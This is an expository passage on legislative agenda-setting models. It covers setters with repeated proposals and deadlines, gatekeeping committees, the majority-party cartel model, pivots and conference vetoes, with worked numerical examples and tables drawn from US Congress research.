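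The setter gains even more power when proposals can include transfers of money between the players. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues prove that any choice then becomes manipulable, as long as no single voter has a veto. Three rounds of voting are enough for this under any rule that requires no more than a two-thirds majority.

Suppose three voters hold 3 units each, the setter holds none, and a voter who is indifferent votes yes. With one round of voting, the setter can take one voter's 3 units with the support of the other two. With two rounds, the setter ends up with 6, and with three rounds, all 9. This happens even if the voters look ahead. If they reject the first of three proposals, two rounds remain, and two of the voters will still end up with nothing, so those two have no reason to vote no to protect the third voter.

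Stricter voting rules slow this process. If a proposal needs *q* votes out of *n*, the setter needs at most *n*/(*n* − *q*) rounds, rounded up. Requiring eight votes out of nine instead of five therefore raises the maximum from three rounds to nine. The setter can also use transfers to pass wasteful projects. In a model of local public works, the setter gets every project approved, including those that cost more than they are worth, and the voters pay the full cost.

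The setter can also exploit voters across separate decisions by rewarding loyalty. Dahm and Glazer (2015), in *A Carrot and Stick Approach to Agenda-Setting*, model a setter who serves for two periods and faces three legislators. Each period's proposal spends a dollar, funded by a tax of a third of a dollar on each legislator. In the second period the setter needs only two votes, so one legislator can pay the tax and get nothing back. Legislators who opposed the setter in the first period can expect to be left out. To keep their chance of being included, all three may approve a first-period proposal that makes them all worse off.

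Dahm and Glazer recount that Senator James Buckley tried to delete 44 public works projects from a bill in committee. The members voted down all of his amendments, then cut the projects in his home state. Entitlements, which fix in advance who receives benefits, weaken this kind of threat because they leave the setter less to give or withhold. Voting one after another instead of simultaneously can also help legislators resist, but a secret ballot alone might not.

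### Removing the deadline

In the cases discussed so far, everyone knew which vote would be the last. Diermeier and Fong (2010), in *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration*, study a setter who can reopen the question indefinitely and find that this freedom weakens the setter.

In their example, three players divide 10 indivisible units. The first player is the setter and also votes, and the status quo gives the players 3, 3 and 4. If they vote only once, the setter proposes 7, 3 and 0, and the second player, who loses nothing, approves it.

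If the setter can always propose again, the second player has to consider what the setter will propose next. Once the third player has nothing, that player will accept a division of 10, 0 and 0, and the second player will lose everything. The second player therefore protects the third out of self-interest, rejecting any proposal that leaves the third with less than 3. The best division the setter can get is 4, 3 and 3.

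A known deadline removes that protection. Suppose the same 10 units are divided over exactly two votes, and only the final division counts. If the first proposal fails, the setter will use the last vote to impose 7, 3 and 0, so the third player will end up with nothing either way. That player has no reason to oppose a first proposal of 7, 3 and 0, even though it leads to 10, 0 and 0. The setter gets 7 units with one vote, 10 with two votes and a deadline, and only 4 with no deadline.

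In *Bargaining over an endogenous agenda*, Anesi and Seidmann (2014) study committees that stop bargaining only when no proposer can or will change the current default. They note that the European Union's Council of Ministers makes more than 80 percent of its decisions without a final vote. The possible outcomes in their model are "immovable" policies, which stay in place once the committee reaches them. With several proposers, a player can be better off without the right to propose.

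Ali, Bernheim and colleagues apply this stopping rule to their four-policy example. If x became the default, the setter would replace it with w. Voters who have reached y therefore treat a proposal of x as a proposal of w, and a majority rejects either one. The setter can get from z to y but no further, whereas three votes with a deadline lead to w. Starting from y, the setter would do better with a single vote, which yields x, than with unlimited votes, which leave y in place. Ali and colleagues prove that, with a finite set of policies and no indifference, unlimited rounds never leave the setter better off than a single vote does.

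The right model depends on the policy. A budget for a particular year has a natural deadline, while a tax code or a pension system continues until someone changes it. Diermeier and Fong therefore expect setters to be stronger on irreversible decisions, such as joining a currency union. But a legislature can revise a policy several times before it takes effect. The US tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 were due to expire in 2010, but Congress extended them to 2012 before they did. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues interpret such changes as successive votes on the policy for a fixed future date.

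An uncertain deadline may not protect voters for long. When money can change hands, a majority-rule setter needs to learn the date only three rounds of voting in advance. A setter without a natural deadline also has a reason to create one, perhaps by declaring a crisis or attaching the issue to a bill that must pass by a certain day, such as a debt-limit increase. Voters who face a sole proposer should therefore be wary of a deadline the proposer chose.

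### Guessing what will pass

Repeated proposals can help a setter who is unsure how the vote will go, even when policy varies along a single line. In *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, Romer and Rosenthal (1979) considered a budget-maximising setter who knows what residents want but not which of them will turn out. The law allows a limited number of attempts, and the status quo stays the same throughout. Residents vote on each proposal without considering that the setter may come back with another. Under these conditions, the setter should propose a high budget first and lower it after each defeat.

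A made-up example shows why. Suppose the status quo is 20, a budget of 80 passes 40 percent of the time, and a budget of 60 passes 90 percent of the time. If there is only one vote, proposing 80 yields 44 on average and proposing 60 yields 56, so the setter proposes 60. If there are two votes, a setter who loses the first can still propose 60 in the second, which yields 56 on average instead of the status quo of 20. Starting at 80 then yields 65.6 on average, compared with 59.6 for starting at 60. The setter therefore proposes 80 first, even though it will probably fail, hoping for a good turnout among residents who want high spending.

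In this model the setter learns nothing from a defeat, because only the turnout was uncertain. Ladha and colleagues, who tested the idea on Oregon school budgets, point out that a setter who is also unsure of residents' preferences can learn from the margin of defeat. The second proposal should then depend on that margin.

The result would also change if residents looked ahead. If they expected 60 to follow 80, some who prefer 80 to the status quo would vote no and wait. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner analyse this problem for a patient proposer who can keep making offers to a single veto player. If the proposer learns only whether each proposal passed, the same analysis applies to a committee, with the median member as the veto player.

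Suppose the status quo is 0 and the proposer wants 100. The median member is at either 40 or 70, and the proposer thinks there is an 80 percent chance that it is 70. A median at 40 will accept anything up to 80, and a median at 70 will also accept 80, so the proposer can get 80 for certain. A median at 70 prefers 80 to 100 but would accept 100 if the only alternative were 0. If the proposer can propose again, though, a rejection of 100 would suggest a median at 40, and the proposer would then drop to 80. A median at 70 expects this, so it rejects 100 too.

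The proposer can escape by starting low, which Ali, Kartik and Kleiner call leapfrogging. The first offer is just under 40. A median at 40 accepts because the offer is almost ideal. A median at 70 is about equally far from that offer and 100, so it is willing to reject the first offer and accept 100 in the second. If the first offer is rejected, the proposer infers that the median is at 70 and can credibly insist on 100. The average outcome is about 88, which is better for the proposer than the certain 80.

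In leapfrogging, the proposal rises after a defeat, which reverses the pattern that Romer and Rosenthal predicted. Whether this happens depends on what each side expects. In other equilibria of the same kind of model, the proposer starts high and quickly gives way, and the veto player's private information removes most of the proposer's power. Under some conditions, a proposer in such an equilibrium would do better with a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, because the veto player expects a proposer who can propose again to back down.

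Voters may also be able to reveal something about their preferences before the first proposal. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) includes a model in which the veto player first sends the proposer a message, and the messages available depend on the veto player's true ideal point. If the veto player reveals that point exactly, a proposer who always wants more will leave the veto player no better off than under the status quo.

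*The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) considers a voter who must accept or reject a proposal but may be unable to evaluate it, in a setting where some policies may not be viable. Suppose the voter's ideal is 30, the proposer's is 80, and the status quo is 0. Viable policies between 0 and 60 help both, while one at 80 helps only the proposer. If the voter can't tell these policies apart, accepting every proposal gives the proposer a reason to choose 80, but rejecting every proposal also blocks the policies that would help both.

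## What a gatekeeper can protect by preventing a vote

A gatekeeper chooses only whether a vote takes place, whereas every setter in the earlier models gained by choosing what to propose. Once a vote takes place, the floor decides the policy. The economists Arthur Denzau and Robert Mackay analysed this power in a 1983 study of legislative committees, and political scientists later applied the same reasoning to majority parties.

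### When to open the gate

Clinton (2007), in *Lawmaking and Roll Calls*, describes a simple version. Everyone knows the status quo *q*, and a gatekeeper with ideal point *g* decides whether to allow action on it. If the gatekeeper refuses, *q* stays. Otherwise the floor takes up the matter under an open rule and moves policy to the median member's ideal point, *m*.

The gatekeeper therefore only has to compare *q* with *m*, and opens the gate if *m* is closer to *g*. If *g* is above *m*, the gatekeeper will keep any status quo within *g* − *m* of *g*, which is the range from *m* to 2*g* − *m*. With the median at 50 and the gatekeeper at 70, the range runs from 50 to 90.

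| Status quo | Gatekeeper's distance from 70 with the gate closed | Gatekeeper's distance from 70 with the gate open | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| 55 | 15 | 20 | 55 |
| 70 | 0 | 20 | 70 |
| 85 | 15 | 20 | 85 |
| 95 | 25 | 20 | 50 |

Policy either stays where it started or moves to 50. The gatekeeper gets 70 only if policy is already there, and cannot move policy from 40 to 60 or from 85 to 75. Shepsle and Weingast call this kind of veto "strictly a defensive tool".

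Blocking a vote can still leave other members much worse off. With the status quo at 70, blocking leaves the gatekeeper 20 units better off than a vote would, and the median voter 20 units worse off. With the status quo at 89, the gatekeeper gains only one unit from blocking and the median voter loses 39. Both would then prefer a compromise at, say, 65, but under an open rule the floor can't commit to stopping there.

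The policies worth protecting mostly come from outside the current floor, often from an earlier legislature, because a floor with its median at 50 would not have set policy at 65. Suppose the median used to be at 65 and the floor set policy there. An election then moves the median to 50. A gatekeeper at 70 can keep the old majority's policy in force after that majority has gone. If the gatekeeper allows even one vote, the floor sets policy at 50, and the gatekeeper cannot restore it to 65.

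The range grows with the gatekeeper's distance from the median. A gatekeeper at 55 protects only 50 to 60, and one at 50 protects nothing. A second gatekeeper matters only if they would block something the first would let through. If gatekeepers at 60 and 70 must both approve a vote, the range is still 50 to 90, because the one at 70 already blocks everything the one at 60 would. Gatekeepers at 30 and 70 together protect everything from 10 to 90. Congress may be closer to this second case. A passage that Cox and McCubbins quote describes it as a "gauntlet of veto gates", with at least one subcommittee and one full committee in each chamber able to stop a bill.

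### Adding a proposal right or a later veto

If the gatekeeper also writes the bill and the floor considers it under a closed rule, the gatekeeper becomes the setter of Romer and Rosenthal's model. If the gatekeeper has a veto after the floor has amended the bill, the floor has to leave the gatekeeper at least slightly better off than before. With the same two ideal points and policies in whole numbers, the outcomes are:

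| Status quo | Gate only | Gate and sole proposal, closed rule | Gate and later veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| 40 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| 85 | 85 | 70 | 56 |
| 95 | 50 | 70 | 50 |

The closed rule lets the gatekeeper move policy to new positions, so the set of status quos that stay in place shrinks from 50–90 to 50–70. When the status quo is 85, the gatekeeper no longer has to accept it to avoid 50. The median voter also prefers the closed rule in this case, because the outcome is 70, which is closer to 50 than 85 is. The median voter does worse under the closed rule when the status quo is 20, 40 or 95.

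The assumption of an open rule fits some legislatures better than others. According to *When Gatekeeping Works* (2023), US House leaders have relied more and more on special rules, which increasingly restrict amendments. For bills that reach the floor under restrictive rules, the closed-rule column may be the better guide.

The later veto also has a counterpart in Congress. The House and Senate must pass identical text before a bill can become law. Shepsle and Weingast reported in 1987 that nearly all major bills went to a conference of members from both chambers to settle the differences. The presiding officers chose these members mainly from the committees that had handled the bill. Each chamber could then accept or reject the conference's version but not amend it. A committee whose bill the floor had rewritten could therefore keep the status quo by refusing to agree in conference. Shepsle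 and Weingast argue that this veto explains much of the committee influence that observers attribute to gatekeeping or to other members' deference.

In the table, the gatekeeper always does at least as well with the later veto as with the gate alone, and at 85 the median voter does much better with the veto. *Gatekeeping*, by Crombez, Groseclose and Krehbiel, likewise finds gatekeeping inferior to another procedure, so it is puzzling that a majority would accept gatekeeping.

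### Guessing what the floor will do

The range from 50 to 90 depends on the gatekeeper correctly foreseeing the floor's amendment. Denzau and Mackay considered both sincere and sophisticated behaviour, and the difference can determine whether the right to block has any value to a gatekeeper.

Suppose the status quo is 85 and a committee whose ideal is 70 receives a bill that would move policy to 70. A sincere committee compares only the bill with the status quo, so it sends the bill to the floor. The floor amends it to 50, which leaves policy 20 units from the committee's ideal instead of 15. Shepsle and Weingast, citing Denzau and Mackay, say that the floor has "rolled" such a committee. A sophisticated committee would anticipate the amendment and hold back the bill, even though the bill as written matches its ideal.

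A committee that always judged bills this way would keep its formal right to prevent a vote but could protect very little. For any status quo other than 70, somebody could write a bill that the committee prefers, get the committee to release it, and let the floor amend it to 50.

A committee that looks ahead can still misjudge the floor. Suppose the status quo is 80 and the committee is unsure whether the median is at 50 or 62. Keeping the gate closed leaves policy 10 units from the committee's ideal of 70. Opening it leaves policy 8 units away if the median is at 62, but 20 if the median is at 50. The committee would gain 2 units or lose 10, so it should open the gate only if it is more than five-sixths sure that the median is at 62. At exactly five-sixths, the median's expected position is 60, which is as far from the committee's ideal as the status quo is. If a committee's loss is proportional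 to distance and it knows that the median is below its own ideal, it can use the median's expected position in place of *m*.

Outcomes are harder to forecast when a bill covers several issues. In Shepsle and Weingast's example with two issues, there is no median policy that the floor is sure to adopt. Some amendments that could pass would leave the committee worse off than the status quo, while others would leave it better off. Opening the gate is risky even if the committee knows every member's preferences, because it doesn't know which majority will form.

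### The majority party as gatekeeper

Studies of committee gatekeeping describe a Congress in which bills move through committees under the traditional procedures known as "regular order". More centralised methods have since replaced most of these procedures, according to *Knowledge, Expertise, and Committee Power in the Contemporary Congress*. The blocking model still applies because the gatekeeper doesn't have to be a committee.

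Cox and McCubbins argue in *Setting the Agenda* that the majority party in the US House acts as a cartel. Its members fill most of the offices that control access to the floor, such as the committee chairs, the speakership and the Rules Committee. At a minimum, the party expects these officeholders not to use their powers to push bills that would pass against the wishes of most of the party (quoted in student notes archived on Wikisum). A party that can enforce this standard acts as a gatekeeper whose ideal point is that of its median member.

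Suppose a nine-member chamber has minority party members at 10, 20, 30 and 40, and majority party members at 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. The floor median is at 50 and the majority party's median is at 70. These are the same two numbers as before, so the majority party protects status quos from 50 to 90, which is its block-out zone. In *Party and Policy in Lineland*, Aldrich, Cox and colleagues define this zone as the range from *F* to 2*M* − *F*, where *F* is the floor median and *M* is the majority party's median. If *M* is below *F*, the zone runs from 2*M* − *F* to *F*.

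Now suppose that the status quo is 65 and the party's leaders let a bill through. The floor amends it to 50. Members vote for whichever policy is closer, so those below 57.5 vote yes and those above it vote no. The bill passes by five votes to four, with four of the majority party's five members against it. The floor has rolled the majority party. Here are the same votes for other status quos:

| Status quo | Vote on moving policy to 50 | Majority-party members for and against | Majority party rolled? |
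|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 to 4 | 5 to 0 | No |
| 65 | 5 to 4 | 1 to 4 | Yes |
| 85 | 6 to 3 | 2 to 3 | Yes |
| 95 | 7 to 2 | 3 to 2 | No |

The party suffers a roll whenever its median member votes no on a bill that passes. The member at 70 votes no if the status quo is closer to 70 than 50 is, which is also what places the status quo in the block-out zone. Leaders who block votes on every status quo in the zone therefore prevent every roll, and they block nothing that most of the party would like to pass. Cox and McCubbins's model, usually called the cartel agenda model, predicts that the floor will never roll the majority party.

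In practice, the theory can predict only that the party controlling the gate will almost never be rolled. Wiseman and Wright (2008), in *The Legislative Median and Partisan Policy*, note that leaders may mistakenly schedule a bill that most of their party dislikes. A party can therefore control the gate and still be rolled occasionally because it misjudged the floor, but if any number of rolls could be explained this way, the theory would predict nothing.

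### How blocking helps a party that cannot control votes

Keith Krehbiel, the best-known critic of party-based theories of Congress, argues that the two parties' efforts to influence members' votes are either negligible or cancel out. If so, policy on each issue should end up where the floor median wants it. To get any other outcome, a majority party would have to keep pressing its centrist members to vote against their own views or those of their constituents.

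Cox and McCubbins reply that a party can gain a great deal without any such pressure. Congress inherits many existing policies, and the majority party decides which of them are open to change. Suppose the nine-member chamber faces many separate issues, with status quos spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each member holds the same position on every issue. If every issue comes to a vote, half the changes move policy up towards the majority party and half move it down. If the party keeps issues in its block-out zone from a vote, only status quos below 50 or above 90 can change. Five-sixths of the changes are then upward, even though every bill that passes sets policy at exactly 50 and every member votes sincerely.

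The remaining sixth of the changes, such as a cut from 95 to 50, move policy away from the majority party's side, but most of the party wants them anyway. Cox and McCubbins likewise say that a Democratic majority will accept some rightward changes when the existing policy is far enough to the left.

Blocking a vote still requires some party discipline. With a status quo of 65, the member at 50 and the four minority-party members all want a vote, and they make up a majority of the nine. If overriding the leaders took no time or effort, the block-out zone would disappear. Cox and McCubbins assume that such appeals to the floor usually take too much of both to succeed. They treat the argument that any majority can force a bill out of committee as a theoretical benchmark, not a realistic description. They also acknowledge that the party must win key procedural votes, which may mean putting pressure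 on its own members. The cartel theory therefore requires less party loyalty than a theory in which leaders dictate votes on policy, but the member at 50 must still side with the party on procedure.

Aldrich and colleagues combine the cartel theory with John Aldrich and David Rohde's theory of conditional party government, in which a majority party whose members agree with one another gives its leaders power to pass the party's programme. If the status quo is 20, leaders who can also propose bills under a closed rule could pass 70, where an open rule would produce 50. This requires more than gatekeeping does, because the leaders would first have to get the closed rule adopted, and the member at 50 would have to vote for it despite preferring the result of an open rule.

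Cox and McCubbins argue that a divided party tends to give its senior members more power to block and less power to propose, because each faction fears what the others would pass. A united party does the reverse. Unity therefore affects the party's ability to change existing policies but not its ability to preserve them.

### Two models without party blocking

Cox and McCubbins compare their cartel agenda model with a floor agenda model, in which parties have no control over what comes to a vote, so every status quo moves to the floor median. If the status quos are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the floor rolls each party on 40 percent of the bills it passes. Under the cartel agenda model, the majority party's roll rate falls to zero and the minority party's rises to two-thirds. The floor rolls the minority on the same bills as before, but those bills are now a larger share of the bills that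 pass.

Wiseman and Wright point out that the models also predict different effects when the majority party's median moves closer to the floor median. If the majority party's median were at 60 instead of 70, the floor agenda model would predict a majority roll rate of 20 percent instead of 40, while the cartel agenda model would still predict zero. A low roll rate is therefore weak evidence of blocking when the two medians are close, and no evidence when they coincide.

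The floor median and the majority party's median are often close. Using members' positions estimated from roll-call votes, Wiseman and Wright found that, over about 150 years, the House median was on average three times as far from the minority party's median as from the majority party's. One likely reason is that when a party gains seats in an election, the floor median moves towards it. Suppose that in the nine-member chamber the minority member at 40 loses to a majority-party candidate at 70. The floor median moves from 50 to 60, the majority party's median stays at 70, and the block-out zone shrinks from 50–90 to 60–80. The zone shrinks because open votes now produce outcomes closer to what the party wants. For example, a status quo of 55, which the party used to protect from a cut to 50, will now rise to 60 on an open vote.

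Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) explains inaction through rules that require more than a simple majority, without giving parties any blocking power. In the US Senate, opponents can usually hold up a bill by filibuster unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate, and a veto override needs two-thirds. The members whose votes complete these larger majorities are the pivots.

Suppose the chamber of nine needs six votes to pass anything. A move downward needs the six lowest members, so it needs the member at 60. A move upward needs the six highest, so it needs the member at 40. No status quo between 40 and 60 can change, because one of these two members will vote against any move. If the status quo is outside that range, the floor median proposes the policy it likes best among those the relevant pivot will accept. For example, if the status quo is 65, the member at 60 is indifferent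 between 65 and 55, so 55 can pass but nothing lower can.

| Status quo | Floor agenda model | Cartel agenda model | Pivot model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 45 | 50 | 50 | 45 |
| 55 | 50 | 55 | 55 |
| 65 | 50 | 65 | 55 |
| 80 | 50 | 80 | 50 |
| 95 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Under both the cartel and pivot models, some policies survive although a majority would change them. The pivot model's gridlock zone lies on both sides of the floor median, while the cartel model's block-out zone lies entirely on the majority party's side. The models differ most clearly on the status quos at 45 and 80, since each predicts a change at one where the other predicts none.

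A change of party control would also distinguish the models. Suppose the member at 50 joins the minority party without changing their views. That party now has five of the nine seats and a median of 30, so its block-out zone runs from 10 to 50. Under the cartel agenda model, a status quo of 80, previously safe, will now move to 50, and a status quo of 35, previously open to change, becomes safe. The floor agenda and pivot models predict no difference, because members' preferences and the number of votes needed are unchanged.

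Roll-call votes are an awkward way to test these theories. Under the cartel agenda model, the members at 50 and 70 vote together on every bill that passes, because the party blocks every bill that would divide them. As Clinton points out, those votes therefore contain no information about how far apart the two members are. If ideal points estimated from successful final-passage votes show a gap between the floor median and the majority party's median, the gap counts against the theory. The same reasoning applies to the two pivots in Krehbiel's theory. Clinton ran this test on the 90th to 106th Congresses (1967 to the start of 2001) and found little support for either theory. The test assumes that members vote on final passage according to their policy preferences, so members who vote to impress their constituents could create a gap even if leaders were blocking bills as the cartel theory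 predicts.

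## Why a majority would put up with a gatekeeper

In the nine-member chamber, party leaders keep a status quo of 65 in place although five members want to move it to 50. Those five could change the rules, since the US Constitution lets each chamber of Congress decide its own procedure. A gatekeeper can therefore defy a majority only as long as some majority allows it. Crombez and colleagues show that the floor could do better by replacing the gatekeeping right with a veto, without making the gatekeeper worse off, which makes it harder to explain why a majority would tolerate gatekeeping.

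### Comparing a gate with a veto

If the floor median is at 50, a gatekeeper at 70 keeps a status quo of 85 in place. Suppose the same member instead had a veto over whatever the floor passes, but could not stop the floor from acting. The floor would offer 55, which is 15 units from the member's ideal, as is 85, and the member would accept, assuming that an indifferent member says yes. The median voter would then end up 5 units from their ideal instead of 35.

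The median voter does better under the veto than under the gate for every status quo *q* between 70 and 90. Under the veto, the floor can get 140 − *q*, so the median voter gains 2(*q* − 70). If the status quo is between 50 and 70, the holder would veto any cut, so policy doesn't change under either arrangement. For all other status quos, the floor gets 50 under both. If status quos are spread evenly from 50 to 90, the median voter's average distance from their ideal is 20 units under the gate and 10 under the veto. The holder's average distance is 10 under both.

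This comparison considers only the floor median and the holder. A member at 90, for example, would rather keep 85 than accept 55. The comparison also assumes that the floor knows what the holder wants. If the floor mistakenly believed the holder was at 65, it would pass 50, the holder would veto it, and policy would stay at 85.

If gatekeeping rights serve a majority so poorly, legislatures should seldom create them. Crombez and colleagues surveyed government institutions and found that codified gatekeeping rights are "rare or nonexistent", even though political scientists routinely assume them in models. Congressional committees don't have such a right in the strict sense, because a committee's refusal to act isn't final. Shepsle and Weingast, whose own model makes the committee a monopoly gatekeeper, acknowledge that a House majority can force a bill out of committee. They add that the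 Speaker can bypass a committee by referring bills elsewhere or setting up special committees.

The House can bypass the Rules Committee too. The Niskanen Center's *Making the Rules of the House* lists several procedures that the House created when the committee held up popular bills: "Calendar Wednesday" in 1909, the discharge petition in 1910 and the "21-day rule" in 1949. A majority can also change who sits on the committee.

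The survey is good evidence that majorities avoid giving anyone an absolute right to prevent a vote. It is weaker evidence of what happens in practice, because a gatekeeper may block a proposal for decades even when a majority could force a vote. The discharge petition was available throughout the 22 years in which the House Judiciary Committee took no action on the Equal Rights Amendment. We therefore need to explain why majorities so often leave such procedures unused.

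### Trading protection between committees

One old answer is that members let other people's committees block bills so that their own committee can do the same. Suppose a legislature has three equal blocs, representing farms, cities and ports. Each bloc gains 10 from its own programme and loses 3 from each of the other two. In free votes, the two blocs that lose from a programme will outvote the one that gains, so all three programmes will end. If each bloc controls a committee that can block cuts to its programme, all three programmes survive and each bloc has a net gain of 4.

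Evans (2011), in *Congressional Committees*, calls this the distributive theory and describes it as the most widely accepted account of the committee system in the 1970s and 1980s. It fits how members choose committees. Members from farm districts seek seats on Agriculture, for example, and committees with the narrowest subjects tend to attract members with strong local ties to them. The theory fits the federal budget less well, because most spending goes to programmes that Congress can't easily steer to particular districts.

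The bargain is also fragile, because the farm and city blocs could keep their own programmes and cut the ports', which would leave each of them 7 ahead instead of 4. Robert Axelrod's work on repeated games gives one reason they might not. In the game described in Nagler (1989), *An Examination of Strategic Opportunities Provided by the Conference Committee Procedure*, two legislators who cooperate get 3 each, and two who cheat each other get 1 each. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the victim gets nothing. If each legislator starts by cooperating and then copies the other's last move, neither gains by cheating as long as the chance of meeting again is at least two-thirds. Axelrod thought longer Senate careers had made cooperation there more common for this reason.

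Shepsle and Weingast doubted that reciprocity could explain so much deference to committees. Members often have good reason to oppose a committee, and nobody has defined how much deference a committee is owed, so it is unclear whether a member who votes for one hostile amendment is cheating. A committee can punish disloyalty only if its bills matter to many members, come up regularly and contain benefits that it can withhold from individual members. A public works committee meets those conditions much better than a committee with a specialised subject.

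### A second chance in conference

Shepsle and Weingast proposed instead that committees can keep bills from the floor because they can veto them later, in the conference between the House and Senate. A committee can still use that veto on a bill that the floor has forced out of committee.

Suppose the status quo is 65 and a House majority forces out a bill that moves policy to 50. The committee, at 70, can refuse to agree in conference, and policy will stay at 65. Members who foresee this won't force the bill out. If the status quo is 85, though, the majority can force out a bill at 56, and the committee will let it become law because it prefers 56 to 85. Shepsle and Weingast accept that a discharge petition would work in cases like this, where the committee's threat isn't credible. On their account, the committee is a veto player, and it can protect only status quos from 50 to 70 against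 a determined majority. That would answer the objection that a gate is worse than a veto, but it wouldn't explain why the majority gives the committee either one.

Shepsle and Weingast examined who sat on the conferences of 1981 to 1983, leaving out some exceptionally large budget and spending bills. On ordinary legislation, fewer than 1 percent of House conferees and about 1 percent of Senate conferees came from outside the committees responsible for the bill. In a sample of 27 of these conferences, members of the relevant subcommittee made up about 90 percent of House delegations and nearly 80 percent of Senate delegations.

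Committees clearly supplied the negotiators. Later the same year, Krehbiel, Shepsle and Weingast (1987) debated whether committees could use that position against their own chamber, in *Why are Congressional Committees Powerful?* Krehbiel argued that committees had never held a late veto that the chamber couldn't get round. Evans summarises the reasons. Either chamber can avoid a conference by accepting the other's bill or by sending amended versions back and forth. House rules require the Speaker to appoint a majority of conferees who support the version the House passed. Only a small fraction of bills go to conference.

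The last of these points is weaker than it looks, since Shepsle and Weingast had already said that up to three-quarters of public laws avoided conference but nearly all the major ones went through it. The rule on appointments, which the House adopted in 1974, is more damaging. It requires conferees who "generally supported the House position as determined by the Speaker". If the Speaker followed it strictly, a committee that had lost on the floor would not get a majority of the delegation. Shepsle and Weingast concede in a footnote that nothing in their theory compels the Speaker to appoint committee members, but they suspect that Speakers do it to stay in office. If so, the late veto rests on the same kind of informal understanding that it was supposed to replace.

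Nagler tested the theory on appropriations bills from 1973 to 1980. A committee that wins its floor votes may have no influence, because it may agree with the floor or report only what it expects to pass. Nagler therefore used roll calls to estimate what members wanted, and looked for cases in which the floor accepted the committee's position although a majority preferred something else. The study found no such deference, whether from the conference procedure or any other source. Nagler also cites earlier work by Krehbiel and Douglas Rivers, which found no sign that the committee had moved the outcome of a Senate minimum wage bill away from the floor median.

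Neither study covers many committees, and Nagler warns against generalising from appropriations. But in Shepsle and Weingast's own figures, committees controlled conferences most completely in appropriations, so that was a promising place to look for the late veto. Evans calls the overall evidence mixed, but the sceptics seem to have the stronger case on whether committees used conferences to defeat their own chamber's majority.

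### Paying a committee to find things out

A majority may also restrict itself because it needs committees to do research. *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees* (Gilligan and Krehbiel 1987) starts from the fact that legislators vote on policies but care about results, and often don't know which results a policy will produce. A committee can find out, but doing so takes its members time and effort. The floor can see whether the committee has done the work but not what it has learned.

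In an invented example, the floor wants a result of 50 and the committee wants 55. The result is equally likely to be 20 above or 20 below the number the legislature enacts. If the floor doesn't know which it will be, it leaves policy at 50 and the result is 20 units from what it wants either way. A committee that does know can, under a closed rule, propose 75 when the result will be 20 lower and 35 when it will be 20 higher. The result is then 55, and the floor accepts being 5 units from what it wants rather than 20.

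If the committee did the research, the floor would do better under an open rule, because it could work out from the proposal which case it was facing and amend the bill to get exactly 50. But the committee has to decide beforehand whether the research is worth doing. Without research, the committee ends up 20 units from its ideal on average. With research, it ends up 5 units away under the open rule and exactly at its ideal under the closed rule, so it gains 15 units under the open rule and 20 under the closed rule. If the effort of research outweighs any gain of up to 18 units, the committee will do it only under the closed rule. Giving up the right to amend therefore moves the floor from 20 units away from its ideal to 5.

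In Gilligan and Krehbiel's full model, the open rule has another drawback. A committee that expects amendments has reason to make proposals that reveal only roughly what it knows, so the floor learns less even when the committee has studied the issue.

The argument fails if the committee and the floor want very different things. A committee that wanted 75 could use its knowledge to produce a result of 70 in both cases, leaving the floor 20 units from its preferred outcome, no better off than when it was guessing. The argument also fails if even a closed rule doesn't make research worthwhile for the committee. Gilligan and Krehbiel point out that the floor has other remedies, such as appointing members whose views are closer to its own or making expertise easier to acquire.

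An argument similar to the one for closed rules, which restrict amendments but don't stop a vote, can also justify gatekeeping. A committee may reveal more of what it knows if it can obstruct bills. If so, a rational floor would make it somewhat difficult, but not impossible, to force a bill out. It would override only committees whose advice it can't believe at all. This fits the House's arrangements better than an absolute gatekeeping right does, but it doesn't easily account for the best-known cases of blocking. Emanuel Celler's refusal to hold hearings on the Equal Rights Amendment gave the House no information, so the value of expertise can hardly explain why members tolerated it.

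### Scarce floor time

A chamber with ten bills and time for three will leave seven without a vote even if nobody wants to block anything, so someone has to decide which bills reach the floor. *The Strategic Construction of the Legislative Agenda* (Bussing 2021) treats floor time in the House as a scarce resource that the majority party allocates. Where a gate and a veto would both preserve the status quo, the gate also saves the time the chamber would have spent debating the bill.

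*Auctioning off the Agenda* (Čopič and Katz 2012) shows that the power to choose among bills can also shape their content. In its example, a defence committee can propose an invasion and a health committee can propose health care for the poor, but there is room for only one bill. Each committee likes its own plan best, no change second and the other's plan least. The scheduler, who chooses between their proposals, likes no change best, the invasion second and the health plan least. If the health committee proposes its plan, the defence committee can propose the invasion and win the slot. The health committee therefore proposes no change, and the scheduler picks that. If the slot went to a committee at random, the result would be one of the two plans.

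The scheduler in this model is not formally a gatekeeper, because every slot must be filled, but still gets the desired outcome. This can benefit the floor. A moderate scheduler can restrain committees with extreme views because they have to compete for time. An extreme scheduler pulls policy toward the extreme, but only until committees would rather keep the status quo than propose what the scheduler wants.

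Members of the House have both granted and withdrawn this kind of power. Gilligan and Krehbiel recount that, until at least 1857, members could appeal against the Speaker's choice of whom to recognise (that is, allow to speak or make a motion). In 1879 the House accepted a report from its Rules Committee that left recognition to the Speaker's discretion, and two years later the Speaker refused to allow an appeal. By 1900, Speaker Henderson would recognise only members whose business he knew in advance. Within about a decade, members took back some of this power by adopting Calendar Wednesday and the discharge petition.

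Floor time is scarce, so a majority needs a scheduler, but it could choose one who shares the floor median's views. In the US House, leaders of the majority party control the schedule, and their party's median member may hold views far from the floor median's.

### Who loses inside the majority party

The cartel theory treats the party as a partnership. Members give their leaders the right to keep bills off the floor, and each expects to gain more than they lose from the blocked bills. In *Unpacking Agenda Control in Congress*, Carson, Monroe and Robinson argue that the gains depend on a member's policy position, and they object to the common reading of such theories, in which everyone in the majority party benefits equally.

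Measure everything from the floor median, so that the block-out zone runs from 0 to *L*, with the party's median in the middle. A majority-party member stands at distance *x* from the floor median, inside the zone. If the party blocked nothing, every status quo in the zone would move to 0, and the member would be *x* units from policy each time. If the party blocks them all, each stays where it is. With status quos spread evenly over the zone and losses proportional to distance, the member's average distance from policy is

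(*x*² + (*L* − *x*)²) / 2*L*.

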